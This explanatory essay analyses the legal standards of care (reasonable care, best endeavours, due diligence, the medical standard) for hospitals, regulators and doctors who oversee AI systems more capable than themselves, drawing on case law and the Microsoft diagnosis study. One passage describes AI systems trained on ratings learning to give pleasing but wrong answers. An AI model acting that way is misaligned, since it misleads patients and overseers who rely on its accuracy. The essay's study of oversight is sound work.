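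Blackpool Airport signed a 15-year agreement in 2005, promising to use its best endeavours to promote Jet2's low-cost services. For four years Jet2 flew outside the airport's normal hours, which in winter were 7am to 9pm, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2012). The airport then refused to keep opening at those times, and lost in the Court of Appeal by a majority. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012) explains that the extra hours were essential to the airline's business model, and that the airport could not escape its promise merely because keeping it was unprofitable.

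The trial judge had distinguished steps within a party's control from attempts to get something from someone else. Macfarlanes' *Using your best endeavours* explains that a party may have to sacrifice its own commercial interests to take a step it controls, but normally not to obtain something from a third party. By this reasoning, a checking firm might have to run a night shift at a loss, but it would not normally have to pay whatever the developer demanded for access to its test results. The loss has no fixed limit, and Bebb's *If your contract has an endeavours clause on it* describes it as a question of fact that depends partly on the contract's terms.

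According to Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours*, an English court will usually enforce a promise to use best endeavours unless its object is too vague or the parties have given no criteria for judging the effort. A court might therefore refuse to enforce a promise to use best endeavours "to keep AI safe", but it would probably enforce one to look for missed cancers in scan reports.

English law uses a partly objective test of a promisor's ability. In *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980), IBM had promised its best endeavours to obtain planning permission. The Court of Appeal asked what a prudent, determined and reasonable owner who wanted the permission would have done. The test covers only steps within the promisor's power, but being less determined or less sensible than that owner is no excuse. A checking firm that could hire an expert or borrow a second system would therefore have to consider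 doing so, even if its present staff were working as hard as they could.

### Due diligence between states

International law places a similar duty on states that supervise private companies. This duty does not bind hospitals or AI developers directly, but the courts that developed it have had to consider supervisors whose abilities differ widely.

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and that state must "ensure" that the company obeys the rules of the Law of the Sea Convention. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted this duty in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The state has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to secure the company's compliance,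 but does not guarantee it. The Chamber called this an obligation of conduct and of due diligence.

The Chamber declined to define due diligence precisely, because its content varies. Measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as scientific knowledge grows, and riskier activities demand more care. Mining requires more care than exploration, and exploration more than prospecting. A state must also act on plausible signs of danger while the scientific evidence is still insufficient, and it is not being diligent if it disregards them. For an overseer of AI, a plausible sign might be a cluster of unexplained errors in one group of patients, even if nobody has yet established that the system caused them.

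A private agreement with the mining company does not satisfy the duty either. The state needs laws and administrative measures. The Chamber noted that outsiders may be unable to see such an agreement or check that the state has met its obligations. The same objection would apply to a government that relied only on confidential promises from an AI developer.

The Chamber also concluded that the general duties of sponsorship are the same for all states, developing or developed. Otherwise companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to escape strict supervision, and states "of convenience" would spread. But the Chamber accepted that the separate duty to take precautions, which applies to states "according to their capabilities", may be stricter for developed states.

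The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave ability a larger role in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It described due diligence as stringent because the threat is so serious. It also in effect required states to use "all the means at their disposal", which makes each state's capabilities a key factor. A richer state has to do more, and a developing state's duty grows with its capacity. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not show a lack of diligence.

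The ICJ limited this excuse. States must actively seek the information they need to assess the danger, and a shortage of means does not justify undue delay or a general exemption. They are also expected to use readily available technology, with caution if it carries its own risks. Under this standard, a poorly staffed AI regulator would have to ask for test results, seek help from better-equipped regulators and use whatever tools it could afford, rather than simply plead ignorance.

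The two opinions differ on how ability should affect the standard, partly because they concern different activities. Every state contributes to climate change, so the ICJ had to set duties for states that could never do as much as the richest, whereas sponsoring a seabed mine is optional. Deploying an AI system or agreeing to check one is usually a choice too, and a weak overseer that can decline the job has less claim to a lower standard. The Chamber's worry about convenience also applies to AI, since a lower standard for weak overseers would give developers and deployers a reason to pick them.

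### Comparing the three standards

Reasonable care, best efforts and due diligence are all duties to try, but they differ in detail.

| | Reasonable care | Best efforts | Due diligence in international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose ability counts?** | A reasonable person's in that role | Usually that of a reasonable party of the same kind; some New York cases look at the promisor's own | The state's own means matter, but seabed sponsors owe the same general duty |
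| **How does cost count?** | Courts weigh the burden against the harm avoided | The promisor may have to accept losses, but in *Bloor* not bankruptcy | Costs count in light of the state's capabilities |
| **Does the standard rise with risk and knowledge?** | Yes, as harm becomes more foreseeable and precautions improve | Yes, if a reasonable party would then do more | Yes, expressly |
| **Who proves what?** | The claimant normally proves breach and causation | The claimant proves breach, but in *Bloor* proof of indifference shifted the burden | For seabed damage, the claimant must prove that the state's own failure caused it |

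### An overseer that does everything it can

Suppose a small firm agrees to check a hospital's cancer-detection system. Its three reviewers work late and read every scan twice but find only two of every 100 errors. Other firms find 40 by running an independent second system, which this firm cannot afford. The reviewers miss a tumour, and the patient's cancer spreads before anyone notices.

In negligence, doing its best does not excuse the firm, just as honest judgment did not excuse Menlove. A court would compare the firm with a reasonably competent one doing the same job, and would probably find a breach. The patient would still have to show, perhaps by running the stored scan through the second system, that better checking would have found the tumour.

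The hospital would normally hold the best-efforts claim, because a patient who is not a party to the contract generally has no rights under it. The firm has a good defence if New York's "own capabilities" test applies, but it probably loses if the court compares it with an average prudent checking firm. Under the UNIDROIT test, the outcome depends largely on which firms are "of the same kind". A hospital that paid for a specialist can expect a specialist's methods, but one that knowingly chose three general reviewers at a low price has a weaker complaint.

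If the firm had guaranteed to find 60 of every 100 planted errors, it would be in breach however hard it had tried. It could not escape the contract merely by showing that the target was impossible from the start, because under Article 3.1.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles initial impossibility does not by itself invalidate a contract. A claim of mistake would also fail if the firm had been grossly negligent in making the mistake or had assumed the risk of it. If the firm knew that it could not do the work and fraudulently kept quiet, the hospital could set the contract aside.

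For due diligence, the overseer would be a state, perhaps a small one whose regulator approves an AI system it cannot properly assess. The ICJ's reasoning might excuse the regulator for missing a danger it lacked the means to discover, provided it had sought information and used the means it had. The seabed opinion is stricter, since a state that chooses to sponsor a risky activity owes the same general diligence as any other state. Neither opinion would excuse a regulator that ignored plausible signs of danger.

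Sincerity alone does not decide any of these claims. The treatise *Farnsworth on Contracts*, quoted in Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours*, distinguishes good faith, which has "honesty and fairness at its core", from best efforts, which has "diligence as its essence". The three reviewers were honest and hard-working, but before they opened the first scan, the firm could have measured its catch rate, told the hospital that it found only two errors in 100, and declined the work or offered a narrower promise. None of this required any skill at finding tumours. The "own capabilities" test should therefore also cover these steps, which makes it less generous to weak overseers than it first appears.

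If the firm had disclosed its catch rate and the hospital had gone ahead anyway, the firm would have a much better defence, and the hospital's decision would come under scrutiny. If no firm could have found the tumour by any affordable method, missing it would breach none of the three duties to try, and the firm would have to pay only if it had given a guarantee.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber faced a similar gap. A mining company might cause damage it could not pay for, even though its sponsoring state had been diligent. Some states argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder. The Chamber rejected this because it would make the state liable without any failure of its own. It suggested that the international body in charge of seabed mining consider a trust fund for the uncompensated damage.

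## How the law treats people who must check experts

Courts have had to decide what landlords, company directors and nurses should do about mistakes made by experts who know more than they do. A landlord who hires engineers to maintain a lift usually cannot tell whether they have done the work well. Directors often know less about accounting than their finance staff, and nurses have less medical training than the doctors they work with. A hospital is in a similar position when it uses an AI system that reads scans better than its own doctors do.

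### Contractors

In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift in a block of flats failed and injured a passenger. The landlord had hired an engineering company to service it every month and report problems, according to LawTeacher's *Haseldine v C.A. Daw* (2021). The engineers had told the landlord that some parts were badly worn, but not that the lift was dangerous. The day before the accident, one of them failed to repack the machinery properly. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord had done enough by employing competent engineers. The work was too technical for the landlord to check, as Case Judgments' *A Quick Summary of Haseldine v Daw [1941]* explains. The engineers were liable, so the passenger received compensation.

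*Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945) had the opposite outcome. A cleaner brushed the snow off a step but left the ice underneath, and a twelve-year-old pupil slipped on it. The school's governors were liable because they had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the cleaner had done the job properly. Case Judgments' *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings [1945]* points out that nobody needs special knowledge to see that an icy step is dangerous.

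Parliament later covered both situations in section 2(4)(b) of the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957*. If a contractor's faulty building or repair work injures a visitor, the occupier is not automatically liable, provided the occupier acted reasonably in hiring a contractor and took "such steps (if any) as he reasonably ought" to confirm that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly. The words "if any" allow for cases like *Haseldine*, where the occupier could not usefully inspect the work. Bailey (2012), in *Occupiers' Liability*, notes that the provision reversed earlier case law in the occupier's favour.

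An AI system is closer to a piece of equipment than to a contractor, but courts have applied similar reasoning to equipment. In *Macquire -v Sefton Metropolitan Borough Council and Another*, a council had left an outside company to supply and maintain its gym machines. The company appeared competent and nobody knew that one machine was defective, so the council was not liable when the machine injured someone.

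That defence is much weaker if the client knows about the danger. In *Alexander v Freshwater Properties* (2012), a landlord's builder removed the outside handle of a heavy front door and left it off for weeks. The door's closing mechanism was unreliable, and a notice asked residents to pull the door shut. Without a handle they had to grip its edge, and Ms Alexander lost part of a finger. Nobody suggested that the landlord had chosen an incompetent builder, but the Court of Appeal still found the landlord personally negligent. Its agent knew about the notice and the missing handle, and the landlord could have fixed the mechanism or asked for a temporary handle. The court held the landlord and the builder equally responsible, as Nearly Legal's *Shut that (undemised) door!* (2012) reports. Similarly, a hospital that knows its AI system often misses tumours in one group of patients cannot defend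 itself by pointing to the developer's good reputation.

### Choosing an expert carefully

American courts often start from section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of the law. The section makes clients liable for physical harm caused by their own failure to take reasonable care to hire "a competent and careful contractor". The Minnesota Supreme Court relied on it in *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024). A farm had hired a neighbouring farm to haul sugar beet, and the neighbour's driver crossed the centre line and seriously injured another trucker. The driver had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired. The first farm had never asked how its neighbour screened drivers.

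The court explained that the care a client must take in choosing a contractor depends on how dangerous the work is and whether an average person could do it. For simple, low-risk work, the client may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that needs special skill, the client may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. So a client who cannot judge the work may have to choose more carefully. A hospital buying a system to look for cancers that its own doctors cannot see would be near the demanding end of this scale.

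The claimant must also show that the harm came from the quality that made the contractor a bad choice. Suppose a hospital carelessly buys a system that nobody has tested on children, and the system misses a tumour in an adult for an unrelated reason. That carelessness would not help the adult's claim.

Minnesota's supreme court recognised the claim for negligent selection, but the injured trucker still lost. The justices split evenly on whether his evidence was strong enough for a trial, which left the lower court's decision for the farm in place. The trial judge thought a client should be responsible for its choice of contractor but not for the contractor's own hiring. A judge on the intermediate appeal court disagreed, reasoning that a jury could find that the farm should have known its neighbour hired drivers carelessly.

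In *Ferguson v Welsh* (1987), a council's contractor subcontracted work despite a ban, and part of a building collapsed on a worker. The House of Lords held that the council was not liable, because it had reasonable grounds to think its contractor competent and no reason to expect it to break the ban. AI agents raise the same problem when they delegate tasks to other agents. A deployer that knows its agent can delegate but sets no limits has less excuse than the council had.

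Public records can also give a client reason to doubt a contractor. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport* (2026), Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his vehicle, and he sued the broker that had chosen the trucking company. Federal regulators had given the company only a "conditional" safety rating because of deficiencies that included driver qualifications, crash rate and maintenance, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *U.S. Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of Negligent Hiring Freight* (2026). The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law did not block the claim, but did not decide whether the broker had been careless. Colodny Fass' *Brokers After Montgomery* advises that brokers who can document a careful review of a carrier's safety information will be much better able to defend themselves.

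A client may also need to check whether the contractor can pay for an accident. In *Gwilliam v West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust and Others* (2002), a Court of Appeal case, a hospital had hired a "splat-wall", a fairground attraction with a small trampoline, from a company it found in the telephone book. The company assembled it badly and a visitor was hurt. The company's insurance had expired four days earlier, and the visitor settled for £5,000. Lord Woolf said section 2(4)(b) was only one example of how an occupier can meet its duty, and applied it by analogy because nobody had built or repaired anything. Two of the three judges thought the hospital should have checked for insurance, but that it had done enough by asking for insurance and paying extra to be covered. Two years later the same court held that clients have no general duty to check a contractor's insurance.

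### Directors and auditors

Directors cannot personally check everything a large company does. Caremark, an American healthcare company, paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the business. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, because the company had run audits and compliance programmes and the claims were weak. But the court said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for reporting important information to them. A sustained or systematic failure to do so could make them liable.

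*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what such a failure might look like. Three people died after ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries was contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The company argued that it followed food regulations and gave the board regular reports on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and nothing in the complaint suggested that the board had a system for monitoring it. The directors could have asked for regular reports on contamination without knowing any microbiology.

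Directors owe these duties to the company, so an injured patient could not sue directly for a breach, and shareholders must prove bad faith, which is harder than proving negligence. But the duties show what a board can do about risks it does not fully understand. *Law at the Speed of AI* applies the same line of cases to AI agents that employees use without approval. It argues that directors ought to know about such use even when nobody has told them, because they must take reasonable steps to stay informed.

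Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on a person's advice, if they reasonably believe the advice is within that person's "professional or expert competence" and the company chose the person with reasonable care. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court explained that shareholders can overcome this protection in several ways, such as by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert or that the problem was too obvious to miss. Section 141(e) refers to officers, employees, committees and "any other person", so it may not protect a director who relies directly on an AI system's answer. A director who relies on a qualified employee's assessment of the system has a stronger claim to protection.

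Directors can rely on experts only up to a point, even when the experts are good. Centro, an Australian property group, published accounts for 2007 that classified about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term, although it was due within a year. The finance staff had made the mistake and the outside auditors had missed it. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia held that the directors had breached their duties by approving the accounts. They had to read the accounts and compare them with what they already knew, though they did not need to be accountants. The debts had appeared in their board papers, and the difference between short-term and long-term debt was basic financial knowledge.

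The English Court of Appeal had been more forgiving of auditors in *Re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896). The mill's manager had exaggerated its stocks of cotton and yarn for years, and the auditors had accepted his certificates. The court held that they were not liable, because they were not experts in valuing stock and could trust an experienced employee whom they had no reason to suspect. Lord Justice Lopes called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", but added that an auditor who finds something suspicious must investigate it fully.

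Yet the auditors could have detected the fraud without knowing anything about cotton. If they had added the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracted the year's sales, they would have seen that the manager's closing figures were implausible. Later courts have expected more of auditors. In the 1960s case *Re Thomas Gerrard & Son*, the auditors noticed altered dates on invoices but accepted the manager's explanation, and the court found them negligent.

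A similar calculation can reveal some of an AI system's failures. Suppose a hospital normally finds six cancers in every 1,000 scans, and its new system reports two in every 1,000 from similar patients. An administrator who has never read a scan can see that the lower rate needs explaining. The comparison would not show which patients were missed, or detect a system that misses some cancers and reports an equal number of false ones.

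### Judges and nurses

American judges must decide whether a jury should hear scientific evidence that the judges may not fully understand. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the families of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a nausea drug the children's mothers had taken. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. The lower courts excluded the families' evidence because scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods.

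The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was too strict a test. Judges should instead decide whether the expert's method is reliable by asking whether other scientists can test it, whether they have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and what standards control its use. General acceptance still counts but is not essential. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". A hospital buying an AI system could ask most of the same questions. The error rate is especially useful, because the hospital can understand it without knowing how the system works.

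*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) involved the situation closest to that of a doctor who has to review a system's results. Dorrence Darling broke his leg, and a doctor put it in a plaster cast. Darling was in great pain, and his toes became swollen, dark and cold, and later lost feeling. He stayed in the hospital for two weeks before moving to another, where surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the first hospital. It said the jury could have found that skilled nurses would have checked his circulation more often and recognised the danger. Their duty was then to tell the doctor, and to tell the hospital's authorities if he did nothing.

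The nurses did not need to know how to set a broken leg, because they could see that the treatment was failing. They also had someone to tell. Doctors who have reason to think an AI system is failing also need someone to tell, and a hospital that gives them only an "approve" button has not provided that.

### The duties that recur

Several duties appear in case after case, and a less expert overseer can perform all of them. The table applies them to the hospital.

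| Duty | Main sources | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose carefully | Section 411, section 141(e) | Ask for the system's error rates on patients like its own before buying it |
| Check what a layperson can check | *Woodward*, *Healey* | Confirm that each scan belongs to the right patient, and compare the number of reported cancers with earlier years |
| Act on warning signs | *Alexander*, *Darling* | Investigate late diagnoses and limit the system's use in the meantime |
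| Keep a reporting system | *Caremark*, *Marchand* | Send every known missed cancer to a committee that can suspend the system |
| Do not rely on someone you have reason to doubt | *Kingston Cotton Mill*, *Thomas Gerrard* | Stop accepting the developer's assurances if its figures do not match the hospital's |

The doctor who approved the missed tumour resembles the landlord in *Haseldine*, since neither could have found the fault by looking. But the landlord had engineers who visited every month. *Haseldine* would not help the hospital much if it had bought the system on the basis of a brochure and never tracked the system's results.

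The overseer also has to be able to see the warning signs. Nurses could see Darling's toes change colour, but a tumour that an AI system misses may not be discovered for months, perhaps at another hospital. The hospital using the system may therefore have to look for warning signs by following up a sample of the patients the system cleared.

### How a novice can judge an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a more general version of this problem, asking how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He identified five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other people's appraisals of their expertise, signs of bias, and their track records.

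Novices often cannot assess an expert's arguments directly, because the arguments depend on facts and methods they do not know. Goldman thought they might still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other cannot reply, the first may have more expertise, or may only be better at debating. An AI system can also give reasons for its answers, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached them. A doctor can still check any facts the system cites. Researchers have tried to make arguments more useful to weaker judges by having two AI systems debate each other.

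Appraisals by others include degrees, professional accreditation and the opinions of people who know the expert's work. For an AI system, the equivalents are a regulator's approval, an outside laboratory's evaluation and reports from other hospitals. Each is only as reliable as the appraiser's methods. If a system detects more than a panel of radiologists can, the panel cannot certify it by reading the same scans, but it can compare the system's past answers with later biopsies.

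Bias is easier for a novice to understand. If an expert earns money from one answer, a layperson can see why that answer deserves more suspicion. A developer has an obvious interest in good test results, so the hospital should ask who paid for the tests and who chose the patients. The system itself can also be biased. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers, which can teach a system to give answers that people like even when those answers are wrong. A novice cannot find this bias by asking about financial interests, but could test for it by asking the system the same question in ways that suggest different answers.

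Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice may be unable to tell whether an expert's earlier answers were right when they were given, but Goldman pointed out that some claims become easy to check later. Only an expert can predict an eclipse years ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a biopsy or the patient's later health may show whether a diagnosis was right. Hospitals would need to follow up negative results as well as positive ones, or the record would leave out many of the system's worst mistakes.

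### Where the comparison breaks down

Human experts usually have licences, and a client can infer more from a licence than from an AI system's test results. People who can diagnose rare cancers can normally also notice that a scan is upside down, so an examination of a few skills can support conclusions about many others. An AI system may do very well on difficult cases but fail on easy ones that no human expert would get wrong. A regulator's approval of the system for one use is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform in another.

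Professionals also have reason to be careful, because mistakes can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. The software has no money or licence to lose. Its developer does, but the developer does not decide each case. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as rewarding them, monitoring their work and punishing misconduct, may work poorly for AI agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

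Whether the expert can be sued also matters to victims. In *Haseldine*, the landlord was excused, but the passenger still received compensation because an engineer had been careless. When an AI system misses a tumour, there may be no careless engineer to sue, so extending *Haseldine* to AI could leave the patient with the whole loss.

The greatest difference concerns Goldman's remaining source of evidence, agreement among experts. Goldman pointed out that extra supporters add nothing if they would repeat a leader's opinion whether it was true or false. Their agreement is useful only if they are more likely to agree when the leader is right. Copies of one AI model can be like those followers. Suppose two systems each misread one scan in ten. The chance that both misread a given scan is:

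- **Independent systems:** 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.
- **Copies that share every error:** 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

If each scan has only two possible answers, the independent systems agree on 82 per cent of scans, and only about 1.2 per cent of their shared answers are wrong. The copies always agree, and 10 per cent of their shared answers are wrong, which is no better than using one copy. Most real pairs fall between these two cases. If the second system repeats six in ten of the first system's errors, about 6.5 per cent of their shared answers are wrong.

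Buying the second system from another company may not solve the problem, because developers often use similar data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even across companies. Human experts can share errors too, as when the senior doctor in *Wilsher* repeated the junior's mistake, but they have at least had different careers and patients. A hospital should therefore measure how often the second system catches the first one's known errors before relying on agreement between the two.

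Copying also helps overseers. A hospital can run a system on 5,000 old scans in a few hours and compare its answers with what happened to the patients, a test it could not ask of an applicant for a radiologist's job. If the scans were not in the system's training data, the results are good evidence about every copy of that version. Because careful selection is much easier with such systems than with people, a court could reasonably expect the hospital to be more careful in choosing one. The hospital would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

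## The medical standard of care when the system diagnoses better

Once a hospital has tested its scan-reading system and found that it outperforms the doctors, each doctor still has to decide what to do when the system disagrees with them about a patient. If the patient later sues, a court will judge that decision by the medical standard of care. Courts have let the profession set much of that standard itself, whereas in most trades common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, as *The T.J. Hooper* established.

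### Bolam and Bolitho

John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital in 1954. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and nobody held him down, and the convulsions fractured both his hips. Some doctors at the time used relaxants or restraint, while others thought these carried their own risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

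Under this test, if some responsible specialists would follow an AI system's reading of a scan and others would rely on their own, a doctor who does either has a defence.

The House of Lords set a limit on the defence in *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. His heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but argued that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe, the only step that would have saved him. Experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable, and the hospital won because the opinion in its favour had a logical basis. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that courts could reject a professional opinion that did not stand up to logic, and that experts who defend a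 practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits.

Courts rarely use their power to reject expert support for a doctor's decision as illogical. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives the example of *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), in which they did. A general practitioner visited a man who had been unwell since a fall eight days earlier, and did not send him back to hospital for a scan. The man had a fractured skull and bleeding around the brain. An expert supported the doctor's decision, but the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence. Such bleeding was unlikely, but its consequences were so serious that leaving the patient at home was not logically defensible. A patient could make a similar argument against a doctor who ignored a readily available AI reading.

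### Helling v. Carey and the 2024 restatement

Malpractice plaintiffs in the United States have traditionally had to show that a doctor departed from what competent doctors in the same specialty usually do. Many states also protect a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a respectable minority of doctors.

The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing the same eye doctors since 1959. In 1968, when she was 32, they tested the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her side vision. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but Washington's Supreme Court reversed the verdict and held them negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

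The court did not work out what such testing would cost. If each test cost $5, finding one case among 25,000 young patients would cost $125,000, not counting the cost of following up false alarms. Saving a young woman's sight might still have been worth that much, but that is less obvious than the court suggested. Washington's legislature passed a law the next year to restore the professional standard, and few courts elsewhere have followed the decision.

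An AI reading that costs a few cents and often finds disease doctors miss has a stronger case than the pressure test. As with that test, its weakness is false alarms, since each one may lead to a biopsy or an operation.

Justice Utter agreed with the result in *Helling* but not with calling the doctors negligent, since they had done everything their profession prescribed. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, because the patient should not bear the loss. The same criticism would apply to a court that penalised a doctor for overriding an AI system when most careful doctors would have done so too.

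In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose legal summaries courts often adopt, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. It requires the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in the circumstances. Custom remains important evidence, but common practice can differ from competent practice, and claimants can use clinical guidelines to show the difference. Under this approach, doctors who don't use a diagnostic system would find it harder to defend themselves merely by showing that few colleagues use it. The restatement does not bind a state until that state's courts adopt it.

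### What Microsoft tested

The strongest recent evidence that a system can diagnose better than doctors comes from a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. The system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors discussing a case.

Many earlier comparisons used multiple-choice questions. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* quotes the objection of Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health unit, that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) therefore turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, in which the doctor or the system has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

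On these cases MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time. General physicians who could use textbooks and the internet were right 36 per cent of the time, and those who could not were right 22 per cent of the time. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. The tests the system chose also cost less.

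Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a real hospital would send such puzzling cases to specialists or a team. The study measured diagnoses, not patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A medical journal also chooses its cases because they are unusual and have an answer, so performance on them is weak evidence of how often a system would wrongly diagnose rare diseases in people who merely have a cold.

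A simulated encounter also leaves out much of what a doctor notices in the room. Researchers who found that another AI model did better than emergency doctors noted that their study used only text, while doctors also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues (The Public's Radio, *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*). Microsoft's researchers next plan to test their system in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital, where it will help decide which patients are most urgent.

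Even if the scores held up in practice, they would not directly show who is right when doctor and system disagree. A rough estimate is possible if their errors are independent. On the very hard cases:

- **Only the system is right:** 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, or 53 per cent of cases.
- **Only the doctor is right:** 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.06, or 6 per cent of cases.

When the doctor and the system disagree and one of them is right, it is the system about nine times in ten, or about eight times in ten on the emergency cases. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, the doctor is the one who is right even less often.

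A doctor who overrides the system on a very hard case therefore needs a strong reason. For the doctor's diagnosis to become the more likely one, new evidence would have to be about nine times as likely if the doctor were right as if the system were. Doctors sometimes have such evidence, for example when they learn that a blood sample came from another patient, or that the patient has just returned from a country where malaria is common and the system has no record of the trip.

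### Will the law require the better machine?

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicts that malpractice law will come to require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than human diagnosis. Hospitals and doctors who don't use it will fall below the standard of care if a patient is harmed. A doctor who uses the system but overrides it will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", because the claimant can show that the system was more likely to be right. The hospital's safest legal course will then be to leave diagnosis to the machine, which may also be cheaper.

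They think this would eventually make diagnosis worse. If a system consistently misread a set of symptoms and every doctor treated patients according to its answer, the records used to train later systems would contain the same mistake, and no data would point to the right diagnosis. The danger grows if a second system chooses the treatment, because patients with the same symptoms would all receive the same treatment and nobody would see how they fared on another. If hospitals have also stopped training specialists, few people will be able to notice the mistake.

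Froomkin and colleagues would therefore change the law so that the standard of care requires meaningful participation by a doctor. They accept that this would be expensive, since hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. They also consider other remedies, including rival teams of systems and a tax on machine diagnosis to pay for a corps of expert radiologists.

Their prediction depends on how quickly the medical standard of care changes. For now, a doctor who gives the usual treatment is normally safe from liability even if an AI system correctly recommended something else, while one who gives an unusual treatment on the system's advice risks liability. Doctors therefore have reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That could change quickly in a specialty whose guidelines recommend using an AI system, and the 2024 restatement would make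 it easier for claimants to rely on those guidelines.

The proposed remedy could harm patients as well as burden hospitals. If doctors can overrule the system and are usually wrong when they do, some patients will suffer so that future records are more reliable. Some evidence suggests that doctors can add to a system's accuracy. Berz describes a study by Max Planck Society researchers of more than 40,000 diagnoses in 2,100 written cases. The AI systems' combined answers beat 85 per cent of the doctors, but groups of doctors and systems together did better than either alone, because doctors and systems made different mistakes. Combining many opinions is different from giving one doctor a veto, however. A hospital could get some of the benefit by recording the doctor's diagnosis before showing the doctor the system's, and investigating when the two differ.

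### Berz's conditions for a duty

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a duty to use or follow a system requires not only better statistics but also approval from regulators, endorsement by a medical institution and enough transparency for a doctor to exercise judgment.

Berz divides transparency into two stages. In the first, pre-deployment transparency, doctors need to know the system's intended use, where its data came from and how well it performs on different patients before they use it. In the second, post-deployment interpretability, they need to be able to understand in clinical terms why the system reached each answer. For example, instead of showing only "malignancy risk: 0.72", the screen might list the size and growth rate of the lump, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

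The table shows what this means for a doctor. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, issues guidance to English hospitals.

| | Using the system | Following its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor may** | Regulators have approved it, it suits the patient, and the patient has given informed consent | The use was proper and the answer fits the other evidence, or ordinary tests confirm it |
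| **The doctor should, or must explain why not** | A body such as NICE also recommends it, and doctors know its scope and limits | The system is also working within its scope, and the doctor can understand the answer in clinical terms |
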